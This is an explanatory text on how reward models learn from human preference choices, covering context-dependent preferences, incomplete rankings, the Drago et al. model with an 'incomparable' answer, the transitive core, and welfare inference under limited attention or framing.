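The approach works only if reward models respond to the context they receive. To test this, Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write prompts, each with two responses and two contexts. Switching the context reverses which response is preferred, so a model without the context can only guess. One prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. A student on a nutrition course should get the response about vitamins and history, and a student entering a business competition should get the one about sales. People who checked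 100 examples of each kind agreed with the intended answer at least 95% of the time.

| Model | Context given as a criterion | Context given as a situation |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral reward model | 86.7% | 74.9% |
| The same model, trained on contexts | 98.5% | 96.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% |

The training examples came from the same source as the test, which gives the trained model an advantage. On a separate benchmark, the training raised accuracy from 67.9% to 78.7%.

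The context sometimes had little effect on models' ratings. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction to give poor responses higher ratings, which should have lowered a model's agreement with people's choices on Chatbot Arena to far below 50%. For one existing reward model, agreement fell only from 77.1% to 71.9%. With the same instruction, agreement was 51.8% for the model trained on contexts and 39.3% for GPT-4 Turbo.

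The context can also be a person's earlier choices. Pitis and colleagues created five fictional users and had GPT-4 Turbo write a profile of each from some of their choices. The trained model correctly predicted 52.8% of the users' other choices with no profile, 63.7% with a profile based on two choices, 76.2% with one based on 32 choices, and 80.3% with the true profile.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reaches a less optimistic conclusion. It argues that a list of choices doesn't contain enough information for a model to adapt to preferences that weren't in its training data, and that recording how long each choice took supplies the missing information. Its simulations used small models trained on synthetic choices. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, could read the responses and had presumably learned what sort of person would want them, which may be why it needed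 so few choices.

A model can also predict well because most people prefer the same response. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test for this. The test swaps the chosen and rejected responses in some of a person's earlier comparisons, keeps only the swaps that reverse the correct answer, and counts how often the model's prediction changes too.

### When the context is unknown in use

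A chatbot usually can't tell whether a tenant is in a hurry. If it has to treat everyone alike, the natural rule is to weight each context by its share of use. Under that rule, it should give the thorough answer if three quarters of use is unhurried, and the short one if three quarters is hurried.

These shares have to come from the chatbot's users, not the labellers. Suppose labellers are in a hurry three quarters of the time because the platform pays them by the task, while tenants are in a hurry only a quarter of the time. A is preferred in 65% of the raw labels but would be preferred in only 35% of the tenants' own choices. A developer who recorded the context can correct this by giving each unhurried label a weight of 3 (0.75/0.25) and each hurried label a weight of 1/3 (0.25/0.75).

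The chatbot could guess the context instead. If it guesses correctly with probability $q$, its answer matches the tenant's choice with probability $0.8q + 0.2(1-q)$. When three quarters of use is unhurried, always giving the thorough answer matches it with probability 0.65. Guessing is therefore better only if $q$ is above 0.75, which is how often the chatbot would be right if it always assumed the tenant was unhurried.

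Weighting by share can also harm people in a rare context. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns from the averaged choices to leave the grants out. Most users have slightly less to read, but a few miss information they need to afford college. A rule based on the worst-off context would keep the grants in.

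Even when a system knows the context, it may not act on it. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight recent chatbots, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference and a request. Each preference and request appeared in two situations, and a good answer would follow the preference in only one of them. When the chatbots chose from four ready-made replies, they got both situations right in 23.6% to 66.4% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in only 3.6% to 18.3%, and they usually followed the preference in both situations. For example, one user drank only hand-poured coffee but had just enough credit for the self-service urn, and Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. Another AI model wrote the situations and a third judged the written answers, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the chatbots mostly erred by following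 the preference when they should not have.

### Which conditions count as a context

Some conditions that change a labeller's choice have no counterpart in use. If she tends to pick whichever response she sees first, a developer could fit one ranking for "shown first" and another for "shown second". But a chatbot shows the user only one response, so the developer would have no basis for choosing which ranking to use. The developer can only average the effect out, as the noise view recommends. Hurry is harder to classify. A tenant with five minutes before a meeting needs a short answer. A labeller who skims because she has 200 comparisons left may be hurrying for reasons no tenant shares, in which case her ranking reflects her working conditions rather than what a hurried tenant needs.

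A separate ranking can also be a consistent mistake. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven language models to compare the same items repeatedly, with the prompt reworded and the order reversed. In nearly every case, no single ranking with independent noise could explain the choices. A mixture of up to five rankings predicted pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as one ranking in most cases, and often better. But some of these rankings were clearly wrong. One model usually placed Denver 41st in a list of 50 US cities by population, but two other rankings, with a combined weight of 41%, placed it third. Chawla and colleagues also found three rankings in people's choices about whom a runaway car should spare. Those choices came from a crowd, so the rankings may belong to different people rather than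 to different contexts.

With enough contexts, the view can explain any set of choices, because no two choices conflict if every comparison has its own context. Pitis and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which the context specifies the preferred response. Predicting the choice from the context is then trivial, but working out the context is as hard as writing the answer.

In a milder example from their results, GPT-4 wrote a possible context for each of 1,000 human comparisons from Chatbot Arena. When it saw only the prompt and the two responses, its contexts raised the trained model's agreement with people's choices from 77.2% to 78.1%. When it also saw which response the person had chosen, agreement rose to 90.9%. This increase is not evidence that the contexts are true, though some may be, because GPT-4 could probably have written equally plausible ones if the choices had been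 picked at random.

A proposed context therefore has to predict choices that were not used to define it. The tenant example passes a small test of this kind, since two score gaps account for all three choice rates in each context. If in a hurry she had instead picked A over B 16 times in 20, B over C 14 times and C over A 14 times, no set of scores would fit. A defender of the view could divide "hurried" into "hurried at work" and "hurried at home" and try again, but the number of choices needed grows quickly. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 1,024 contexts, and comparing each of the three pairs 20 times in every context would take 61,440 choices. Fewer would be enough if each condition had much the same effect whatever the others were, but that is a further assumption to test. At some point the developer has to stop dividing and either treat any remaining conflicts within a context as noise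 or leave the responses unranked.

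## The view that conflicting choices leave responses unranked

A developer can also leave two responses unranked when the labeller's choices between them conflict. In the tenant example, the labeller prefers A when in a hurry and B otherwise, which doesn't show that either is better overall. A reward model that gives each response a single score can't leave them unranked, because either one scores higher or they tie.

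Long before reward models existed, economists argued that a person's preferences may leave some options unranked. The standard theory of choice under risk, which von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, includes a completeness axiom, under which a person given any two options either prefers one or is indifferent. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called this perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He thought they all described people inaccurately, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational choice.

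A person may have no honest answer about situations she will never face, and she may prefer not to decide comparisons that are too complex for her to judge. She may also have only a rough answer. For example, she might prefer cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefer the gamble if the chances are reversed, but decline to name the exact chances at which she would switch. Aumann doubted that rationality required her to name them. A labeller may have similar trouble comparing responses about renting a flat if she has never rented one, or choosing between a clear response and a more complete one.

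Many philosophers agree that rationality doesn't require completeness, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*. Most decision theorists instead accept Richard Jeffrey's weaker demand that a person be able to fill the gaps in her ranking without breaking the other rules of rationality. The main such rule is transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. A labeller who ranks A and B above C, but not against each other, meets Jeffrey's demand because she could later put either of them first. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A fails it because her preferences already break transitivity.

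Labelling screens that require a choice hide the cases where a labeller can't rank the answers. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) prove that if a labeller has to choose between incomparable answers, her choices will seem irrational when a system learns from them. She may pick at random and reverse herself the next time. The system can't distinguish this from a mistake, so Benavoli and his co-authors conclude that developers should stop assuming that preferences are complete.

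### The unambiguous choice relation

The developer then needs a rule for which pairs to leave unranked. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, propose one that uses only a person's choices and makes no claim about the motives behind them. They describe each choice situation by the set $S$ of options available to the person and an ancillary condition $d$, a feature of the situation that may affect her choice but that the evaluator doesn't treat as relevant to how good the options are. Their examples of ancillary conditions include the time of the choice, how the options are presented, and an arbitrary number the person has just seen.

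Let $C(S,d)$ be the options she is willing to choose from $S$ under condition $d$. The unambiguous choice relation, written $P^*$, is then

$$x\,P^*\,y \quad\text{if and only if}\quad y \notin C(S,d) \text{ for every } (S,d) \text{ with both } x \text{ and } y \text{ in } S.$$

Option x ranks above option y if a person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the other options or conditions. Suppose a shopper buys strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but buys nothing when there are thirty. Each time he rejected the option he chose the other time, so this relation does not rank buying the jam against buying nothing. Bernheim and Rangel think either could reasonably count as his best option.

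The result depends on which conditions the evaluator treats as ancillary. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a condition would stay the same if someone else chose for the person. Someone choosing between a red car and a green one for a woman can sensibly ask which she would choose, because the colour doesn't depend on who is choosing. The colour is therefore part of the option. They also treat hunger as relevant to how good an option is, so a meal eaten when hungry is a different option from the same meal eaten when full. The order in which the woman sees the cars matters only to the act of choosing, so it is ancillary.

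By this test, hurry may or may not be ancillary. A tenant who has five minutes to read an answer is in a hurry when she uses it, so a short answer read in five minutes and a short answer read at leisure are different options for her, and each situation can have its own ranking. A labeller rushing through a long queue is in a hurry only while she chooses, so her hurry is ancillary and her conflicting choices leave A and B unranked.

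Bernheim and Rangel warn against putting too much into the description of an option. If the description included every feature of the situation, each option would be available in only one situation, and we could learn nothing about one situation from a person's choices in another. The context view has the same problem when every comparison has its own context.

### No cycles and no overruled choices

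A ranking that puts x above y, y above z and z above x is useless for choosing among the three. Bernheim and Rangel prove that the unambiguous choice relation never contains such a cycle if every finite set of options comes up as a choice under at least one condition and the person always chooses something.

Suppose the relation contained such a cycle. By the first assumption, the person at some point chooses from exactly x, y and z, and by the second, she picks at least one of them. She can't pick y, because she never picks y when x is available. Similarly, she can't pick z because y is available, or x because z is available. That leaves nothing for her to pick, which contradicts the second assumption, so the cycle is impossible. The same argument works for a cycle of any length.

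Ordinary preference data don't satisfy the first assumption, because labellers see only two responses at a time. In an example from Bernheim and Rangel, a person picks a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. These four choices rank a above b and b above c, but leave a and c unranked because she has chosen each of them when the other was available. Without the three-way choice, the relation would also rank c above a, forming a cycle. A developer who wants the guarantee would have to show labellers larger sets of responses, at least where their pairwise choices form a cycle.

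The second result concerns how many pairs the relation ranks. A ranking overrules a person's choice of y from a set containing x if it places x above y. The unambiguous choice relation never overrules a choice, because it places x above y only if she never picks y when x is available. A ranking with no pairs never overrules a choice either, so this property isn't enough by itself.

If another ranking never overrules a choice and places x above y, then the person must never pick y when x is available, since the ranking would overrule that choice. This is the condition for x to be unambiguously chosen over y, so the unambiguous choice relation contains every pair that the other ranking contains. The relation therefore ranks as many pairs as possible without overruling any of the person's choices. In the tenant example, a reward model that scores either A or B above the other overrules 20 of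 the labeller's 40 choices between them.

### Missing data and real conflict

Taken literally, the rule ranks nothing in the tenant example. The labeller picked the evasive response C over A in 8 of 40 comparisons, and over B in another 8, so neither A nor B is unambiguously chosen over C. A single slip unranks a pair, and more comparisons make at least one slip more likely. If she picks A over C 99% of the time, the chance that she never picks C is 82% after 20 comparisons but 13% after 200.

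The rule assumes that what she is willing to choose in each context is known. When her choices include random errors, a developer has to estimate this first, and the majority of her choices in each context is the natural estimate. Variation within a context is then treated as noise, and the rule ranks one response above another only if the majorities agree across contexts. A beats C by 18 to 2 when she is in a hurry and by 14 to 6 when she isn't. B beats C by 14 to 6 when she is in a hurry and by 18 to 2 when she isn't. The rule therefore ranks both above C. It leaves A and B unranked because most of her choices favor one of them when she is in a hurry and the other when she isn't.

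Two of these majorities are weak evidence. If the labeller picked at random between B and C when hurried, she would still choose B at least 14 times in 20 with a probability of 0.058. A developer who accepts only results with a probability below 0.05 couldn't rank B above C, or A above C, since A also won only 14 of the unhurried comparisons. All three pairs would then be unranked.

Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, distinguish two reasons why a person may find options incomparable. She may lack information, find the question ambiguous or be somewhat irrational, or she may see a real conflict between the options. A developer who infers gaps from choices has to make a similar distinction. The gap between B and C comes from too little data. If she kept choosing B at the same rate in a hurry, B would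 win 28 of 40 comparisons. The probability of at least 28 wins would be 0.008 if she were choosing at random, so the developer could rank the pair. The gap between A and B comes from a conflict, which more comparisons would only confirm. She favored A by 16 to 4 in one direction and B by 16 to 4 in the other, and random choices would give a particular response a majority at least that large with a probability of 0.006.

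Requiring agreement also produces more false gaps as the number of contexts grows. Suppose she picks A over C 70% of the time in each of ten contexts and makes 20 comparisons in each. A has a 95% chance of winning a majority in any one context, but only a 61% chance of winning one in all ten. In the other 39% of cases, she has the same preference in every context, but the developer would leave the pair unranked. The developer should therefore record how much evidence there is on each side of a gap.

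### Several scores for each response

Giving each response a single score always produces a complete ranking, but giving it a list of scores can leave some pairs unranked. In the tenant example, each response can have one score for hurried use and one for unhurried use: (2.2, 0.8) for A, (0.8, 2.2) for B and (0, 0) for C. If x ranks above y only when it has the higher score in every position, A and B both rank above C, and neither ranks above the other. This is the same result as for the rule of majorities in every context, but in a form that a reward model could compute.

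Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without completeness. A person with gaps in her ranking can still have a utility function that gives x a higher value than y whenever she prefers x. But a higher value no longer implies a preference, because the function also gives different values to options she has no preference between. A single function therefore doesn't show where the gaps are.

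A set of utility functions can represent preferences that leave some options unranked. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, study preferences over gambles that satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness. They prove that, under a technical condition on the prizes, a set of utility functions represents such preferences, meaning that the person finds x at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high an expected value. Economists call this a multi-utility representation. The functions needn't correspond to anything in the person's mind, and in general there may be infinitely many of them. A vector of scores is the case with a finite number, which is also easier to handle mathematically. In a correction to his original paper, Aumann (1964) reported that one of his theorems was false as stated but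 true when a finite number of linear functions define the preferences.

Bernheim and Rangel connect these functions to contexts. They assume that a person's choices under each ancillary condition maximise some utility function, and that every set of options can come up under every condition. They prove that x is then unambiguously chosen over y exactly when all of these functions give x the higher value. The context view's separate rankings can therefore be combined into one ranking with gaps. When the context is unknown, a defender of the context view averages the rankings, weighting each by how often it is used, while a defender of gaps keeps only the pairs on which all the rankings agree.

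A list of scores also distinguishes incomparability from indifference. If two responses are equally good in both situations, correcting a spelling mistake in one makes it better than the other. If they are incomparable, a small improvement can leave them unranked. For example, raising A's scores from (2.2, 0.8) to (2.3, 0.9) still doesn't put it above B. The small-improvement test is based on this difference.

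With two contexts, any pair of responses can be described by the average of its two score gaps, $g$, and half the distance between those gaps, $s$. A leads C by 2.2 in the hurried context and by 0.8 in the other, so $g$ is 1.5 and $s$ is 0.7. The gaps between A and B are 1.4 and −1.4, so $g$ is 0 and $s$ is 1.4. The two contexts rank a pair in opposite orders whenever $s$ is larger than the absolute value of $g$.

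### A model with four possible answers

Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model to labellers who can say that two options are incomparable. They report that developers usually discard pairs on which a labeller can't decide, and argue that this loses information about where the labeller's objectives conflict. They cite an experiment by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), in which people who could postpone a choice chose more consistently than people who had to make one.

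The labeller gives one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each option has $d$ scores, one for each objective. For a self-driving car, the objectives might be speed and safety. If $\delta_1, \dots, \delta_d$ are the gaps between the two options' scores, the model gives each answer a score of its own:

| Answer | Score of the answer |
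|---|---|
| First is better | $\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d)$ |
| Second is better | $-\tfrac{1}{2}(\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_d)$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\sqrt{d}\,\mathrm{std}(\delta) + \beta$ |

The probability of an answer is $e$ to the power of its score, divided by the sum of $e$ to the power of each of the four answers' scores. The numbers α and β represent how readily the labeller calls options equal or incomparable. The standard deviation, $\mathrm{std}(\delta)$, is large when one option is much better on some objectives than on others, and γ is the labeller's sensitivity to this variation. With one objective and only the first two answers allowed, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

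With two objectives, the score for "first is better" is $g$, and the score for "incomparable" is $\sqrt{2}\,\gamma s + \beta$. If hurried and unhurried use are the two objectives in the tenant example, with α at 0.5, β at 0 and γ at 1, the four answers for A against B score 0, 0, 0.5 and 1.98. Raising $e$ to these scores gives 1, 1, 1.65 and 7.24, which add up to 10.89, so the probability of "incomparable" is 7.24/10.89, or about 66%. For A against C, the scores are 1.5, −1.5, 0.5 and 0.99.

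| Answer | A against B | A against C |
|---|---|---|
| First is better | 9% | 50% |
| Second is better | 9% | 2% |
| Equally good | 15% | 18% |
| Incomparable | 66% | 30% |

An ordinary reward model would predict an even split between A and B, as it would for two copies of the same response. Here, "first" and "second" are still equally likely, but most of the probability goes to the answer that describes the conflict. Two copies of the same response would have no score gaps, so "equally good" would be the most likely answer, at 35%.

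Drago and colleagues set out requirements for any such model. The most likely answer should be "first is better" when the first option is far better on every objective, and "second is better" when the second option is. It should be "equally good" when there are no gaps between the options on any objective, and "incomparable" when each option is far better than the other on some objective. They prove that their model meets these requirements if α is positive, β is zero or negative, and γ is above a minimum that depends on the number of objectives. With two objectives, any positive γ is enough.

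"Incomparable" has a 30% chance for A against C, even though A is better in both situations, because the standard deviation measures how unequal the gaps are, not whether they have opposite signs. With gaps of 3 and 0.1, the first option is again better in both situations, but "incomparable" scores 2.05 and "first is better" only 1.55. Drago and colleagues consider a further requirement that rules this out. With two objectives, their model meets it if γ is below about 0.71, so the value of 1 used above is too high. Lowering γ to 0.5 gives a 42% chance of "incomparable" for A against B and a 56% chance of "first is better" for A against C. With more than three objectives, no value of γ is certain to satisfy every requirement.

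### What training can recover

Developers would fit this model in the usual way, by minimising the penalty on the recorded answers. In the Bradley-Terry model, that penalty is a convex function of the score gap, so its value halfway between any two points is never above the average of its values at those points. The curve therefore has a single valley, and training that moves downhill from any starting point heads towards the lowest value.

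The new model loses this property. Suppose a labeller has said that two responses are incomparable. The penalty on that answer is 0.41 whether the current gaps are (1.4, −1.4) or (−1.4, 1.4). Halfway between them, at (0, 0), "incomparable" has a probability of only 22% and the penalty is 1.54. The penalty is therefore low in two separate regions, and training may end up in either one.

A different formula wouldn't remove the ridge. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that satisfies their requirements has a convex penalty for all four answers. They trace this to a symmetry. Two options remain incomparable when swapped, so a set of gaps and its opposite must both make "incomparable" likely, but the point halfway between them must favour "equally good". Training can therefore stop at a solution that is better than every nearby alternative but not the best overall.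 Their bound on the resulting error includes a term that is proportional to how often the labeller answers "incomparable" and doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. For two objectives, they also give a procedure that finds the best solution.

Even with unlimited data and perfect training, the answers don't fully determine the scores. They determine the sum of an option's scores, up to a constant that is the same for every option. With two objectives, the answers don't show which objective is which, or how large the conflict between the scores is, because doubling the conflict and halving γ gives the same probabilities. With three or more objectives, infinitely many sets of scores fit equally well. A developer could still rank options by the sum, but that ranking would be complete, and the developer introduced the extra scores to avoid a complete ranking.

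The developer must also fix the number of objectives in advance. Drago and colleagues say she only needs to know which criteria matter and tell the labeller what they are. She could try to infer the number from data instead, but they note that finding the smallest number of scores that represents a given ranking is NP-hard, so no efficient method is known. They illustrate the model in a small grid world and don't test it on chatbot responses.

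Drago and colleagues' model also differs from the tenant example, because it describes someone who sees several objectives at once and reports that they conflict. The labeller in the example has a clear answer each time, so she never reports a conflict. To use their model, a developer would have to ask her to consider both situations before answering. Otherwise, the developer has to infer the conflict by comparing choices from different contexts, which requires a record of those contexts.

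### How much unanimity leaves unranked

Ranking one response above another only when it wins in every context can leave few pairs ranked. In the earlier example of X, Y and Z in three contexts, no pair is ranked, because each response loses to each of the others in at least one context. If the rankings in different contexts were random and independent, the order would match, on average, for half of all pairs across two contexts, one pair in 16 across five, and one in 512 across ten. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that their relation can be extremely coarse when choices conflict severely.

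They reply that people's choices are usually more coherent than that, and they prove that their criterion approaches the standard one as the inconsistencies shrink. The numbers $g$ and $s$ illustrate why. If being in a hurry moved every score gap by at most 0.2, the contexts could disagree only about pairs whose average gap was below 0.2. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a labeller picks the better of two such responses no more than 55% of the time, so leaving them unranked loses little. Missing rankings matter most where context has a large effect, which is also where a single ranking would mislead the developer most.

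A developer could accept less than full agreement, for example by ranking x above y if x is better in contexts that account for at least 60% of use, but this can bring cycles back. Suppose three contexts are equally common, and three responses rank, from best to worst, x, y, z in the first, y, z, x in the second and z, x, y in the third. Then x beats y in two of the three contexts, y beats z in two, and z beats x in two.

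A higher threshold prevents short cycles but not long ones. No ranking contains a complete cycle, so in each context at least one step of the cycle fails. In a cycle of $n$ steps, some step must therefore fail in at least $1/n$ of use. A threshold above two thirds rules out cycles of three responses, but ruling out cycles of 100 requires a threshold above 99%. Since a chatbot can write a practically unlimited number of responses, only unanimity rules out cycles in general.

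Unanimity also protects people in rare contexts. In the college example, the students who need the grants could by themselves prevent an answer that leaves them out from ranking higher. A rare context in which the labeller misread the responses can prevent a ranking in the same way. Bernheim and Rangel would exclude the choices she made under a misunderstanding, which can only add pairs to the ranking.

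### Cycles in pairwise choices

A labeller who sees only pairs can still choose in cycles, and the unambiguous choice relation may then contain the same cycles. Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule for this kind of data. Write $x \succsim y$ if the labeller chooses x over y or is indifferent between them. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every response z:

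- whenever $z \succsim x$, also $z \succsim y$;
- whenever $y \succsim z$, also $x \succsim z$.

The core ranks x above y only if x does at least as well as y against every response. The hurried labeller chose A over B 16 times in 20, B over C 14 times and C over A 14 times, and we count the majority as her choice. Suppose she also compared each of them with a response D about car insurance and always rejected D. The core doesn't rank A above B, because C beats A but not B. For the same reason, it doesn't rank B above C or C above A. It still ranks A, B and C above D, because D loses to all three.

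Scores fitted to the same choices would rank A first, C second and B third, the order of their total wins. C would score slightly higher than B, even though she chose B over C 14 times in 20. The core gives the developer less to train on, but every ranking in it agrees with a majority of her choices.

The core can also rank options that a person can't tell apart. In the coffee example, where each cup has one more grain of sugar than the last, suppose the drinker prefers less sugar but notices only differences of at least 100 grains. Cups 300 and 301 taste the same to her. But she prefers cup 300 to cup 400, and she can't tell cup 301 from cup 400. She also prefers cup 201 to cup 301, but she can't tell cup 201 from cup 300. Cup 300 therefore does at least as well as cup 301 against every other cup and better against some, so the core ranks it higher.

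Nishimura sets six conditions for inferring preferences from pairwise choices and proves that only the method that yields the core satisfies all of them. One condition is that the method must not rank x at least as high as y if the person always chooses y. Another is that it must keep any observed preference that isn't part of a cycle. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, define a related core for choices between gambles as the largest transitive part of the person's preferences that also satisfies the independence axiom of utility theory and fits coherently with her other choices.

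The transitive core doesn't detect conflicts between contexts. Nishimura treats a person as indifferent between two options if they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. In the tenant example, the labeller chose every response over every other at least once, so this convention would tie all three. If the developer instead pools the contexts and ranks each pair by majority choice, A and B tie above C. Either way, a conflict between A and B is treated as indifference. To avoid this, a developer could compute a core for each context and keep only the pairs on which the cores agree.

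Nishimura also means something different from Aumann by a gap. Nishimura assumes that the person has a complete and transitive preference and that her cycles come from mistakes. When the core leaves two responses unranked, she does prefer one or is indifferent, but her choices conflict too much for anyone to infer which. Better evidence could close this kind of gap, for example by showing which of her choices were mistakes. Aumann allowed for gaps in the preference itself, which evidence couldn't close because there would be no preference to discover.

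## The view that only some choices reveal what is good for the person

On this view, a choice is evidence of what is good for the labeller, which economists call her welfare, only if she understood the options and noticed what mattered about them. A reward model should therefore learn from choices made in conditions where people choose well. If developers could tell which of a labeller's choices were mistakes, they could discard those and rank the responses by the rest.

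In the tenant example, B ranks first if the labeller chooses well when she has time, and A ranks first if she chooses well in a hurry. Her mistakes can all favour the same option, unlike the random errors in the noise view. If she made 30 of her 40 comparisons between A and B in a hurry and missed half of B each time, most of her choices could be wrong, and collecting more of them wouldn't help.

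### Evidence that the person misunderstood

Bernheim and Rangel start from the unambiguous choice relation, which counts every choice, and would exclude a choice only on evidence that the person was wrong about what she was choosing between. She may have paid attention to only some of the options, forgotten a relevant fact, or wrongly predicted what would follow. In one of their examples, a man picks x when someone describes the options aloud and y when part of the description is in writing. If we learn that the room was dark, we should go by his choice of x.

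On this view, a mistake is a choice that someone makes in a suspect situation and that is contradicted by their choices in situations that aren't suspect. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before they step into the road, and are hit by cars coming from the right. They don't step out when they notice the traffic. They are wrong about what their options are, and stepping out would make sense if the road were as clear as they think.

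Suppose a developer finds that the hurried labeller never scrolled past the first half of B. The developer can discard those choices because the labeller was comparing A with only half an answer. The remaining majorities rank B above A. If the labeller read all of B and still chose A, the developer has no misunderstanding to justify discarding her choices, and the pair stays unranked.

Usually the developer knows only that she was in a hurry. Bernheim and Rangel suggest treating a condition as provisionally suspect if reasonable people agree that it makes information hard to take in, and then checking whether the conclusions change when choices made under that condition are included again. The conclusion about A and B does change, so the developer would need to find out what she had read.

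Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with going by what the labeller usually chooses. First, there are many ways to count how often a condition occurs. Second, a person may choose best under a rare condition, for example if she understands the information only when it is presented in a particular way. The developer also cannot settle the matter by asking her which of her choices to respect. Her answer would be another choice, made under its own conditions, and the developer would need a further reason to give it priority over the others.

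### Inferring what a person overlooked

Developers rarely have direct evidence of what a labeller noticed. Some economists instead assume a theory of attention and use it to infer from people's choices what they overlooked. *Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (Patel, 2025) assumes that a shopper considers only goods priced below a personal limit and then picks the best of those. It also assumes that all shoppers have the same preferences but different limits.

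Suppose 60 of 100 shoppers buy a lamp at £10, 30 buy it at £20, and sales reach zero only at £30. On the standard reading, the 30 who stop buying when the price rises from £10 to £20 value the lamp at between £10 and £20, so each loses less than £10 from the rise. On Patel's attention theory, the lamp is worth £30 to everyone, and those 30 shoppers have stopped considering it. Each loses £20, the difference between the lamp's value and its old price. Patel proves that this theory can explain any choices that a widely used version of the random-utility model can explain, and that it always implies losses at least as large. It is impossible to tell from the sales figures alone which account is right.

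The two methods can also rank the same options in opposite orders. A shopper with a limit of £15 never buys the lamp at £20, so the unambiguous choice relation ranks keeping the £20 above having the lamp. On Patel's theory, she would be £10 better off with the lamp. Patel reports that Masatlioglu and colleagues found a similar conflict in 2012 with a different model of attention, and that their model's ranking can also be incomplete.

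Bernheim and Rangel could agree with Patel about this shopper if they had evidence that she never looked at the lamp. Patel's method doesn't need that evidence because the theory implies that she didn't look, but if the theory is wrong, the method will overrule shoppers who looked at the lamp and didn't want it. A developer could adopt a similar theory about labellers, that they consider only responses below a certain length when busy. If B were over that length, a hurried choice of A over B would then reveal nothing about B, but the developer would be right to ignore that choice only if labellers really do skip long responses.

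### What consistent choosers reveal about the others

Another approach starts with the people who make the same choice however the decision is presented. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, study frames, which are features of a decision that affect what people choose but not what they prefer. In their example, a company asks customers for permission to use their data, and 40% give it when they have to opt in, while 65% give it when they have to opt out.

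Goldin and Reck assume that customers are randomly assigned to a version, that anyone who would make the same choice under both versions prefers that choice, and that making an option the default never causes anyone to reject it. Under these assumptions, 40% of customers would give permission under either version, 35% would refuse under either, and 25% would choose whichever option is the default. Of the 75% who choose consistently, 40/75, or about 53%, prefer to give permission. The company can calculate these shares even though it sees each customer choose only once.

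The preferences of the other 25% are harder to establish. The share of all customers who prefer to give permission could be anywhere from 40%, if all of this group would rather refuse, to 65%, if none would. To apply the 53% figure to everyone, the company has to assume that whether a customer follows the default is unrelated to what she prefers. Goldin and Reck call this assumption consistency independence and expect it to fail in many cases. People take more trouble over a choice when they have more at stake, and those who prefer one option may have more at stake than those who prefer the other.

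This could easily happen with labellers. Suppose 100 people compare A and B both in a hurry and at leisure. Forty always choose B, ten always choose A, and 50 choose A in a hurry and B at leisure. Four fifths of the consistent labellers prefer B, so under consistency independence four fifths of the 50 who switch do too. But perhaps 60 of the 100 prefer B, and 40 of these care enough about the details to read closely even in a hurry, while only ten of the 40 who prefer A still choose it at leisure. The choices would be the same, but only 20 of the 50 who switch would prefer B.

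Goldin and Reck offer two ways to weaken the assumption that consistency is unrelated to preference. One is to compare people with similar characteristics, such as labellers who have all rented a flat, so that the assumption has to hold only within each group. The other is to find something that makes people more susceptible to the frame without changing what they prefer. They give time pressure as one example.

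Suppose the frame is the order in which labellers see A and B. With plenty of time, 60% choose B when A comes first and 70% when B comes first, so 60% always choose B, 30% always choose A, and 10% choose whichever comes first. Under time pressure, 40% always choose B, 25% always choose A, and 35% choose whichever comes first. Time pressure has made 25 in every 100 labellers inconsistent, of whom 20 had always chosen B and five had always chosen A. The developer learns that 80% of this group prefer B, and might guess that the same is true of the 10% who are inconsistent even with plenty of time. In that case, 68% of all labellers prefer B (60% plus 80% of 10%).

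The calculation assumes that being rushed affects how well people choose but not what they want. That may be true of a labeller with a long queue, but whether it is true of a hurried tenant is in dispute.

The other assumptions can also fail. If the default puts some people off, the 40% and 65% in the data example show only that between 5% and 100% of customers prefer to give permission. A majority can even choose one option under each frame while most people prefer the other. If every labeller misses the same misstatement of the law, their agreement across contexts doesn't show that the response is good. Goldin and Reck acknowledge that their method corrects only mistakes caused by the frames they observe.

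### Attention as a multiplier

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, puts limited attention into the Bradley-Terry model itself. The log odds of choosing one response over another become

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here Δ is the true difference in value, meaning the difference the labeller would find if she considered everything relevant. The multiplier β, which is separate from the training penalty of the same name, measures how much attention she gives to this comparison. The default η is a bias towards one response regardless of Δ, such as a habit of picking the first or tidier one. When β = 1 and η = 0, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model.

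The equation draws on economists' work on rational inattention, in which a person weighs the benefit of knowing more against the effort of finding out. If each unit of information takes effort κ to acquire, attention is 1/κ, and the default reflects what the person tends to choose before she examines the evidence. Xing presents the equation as a simplified description that this theory motivates, and derives it exactly only under special conditions.

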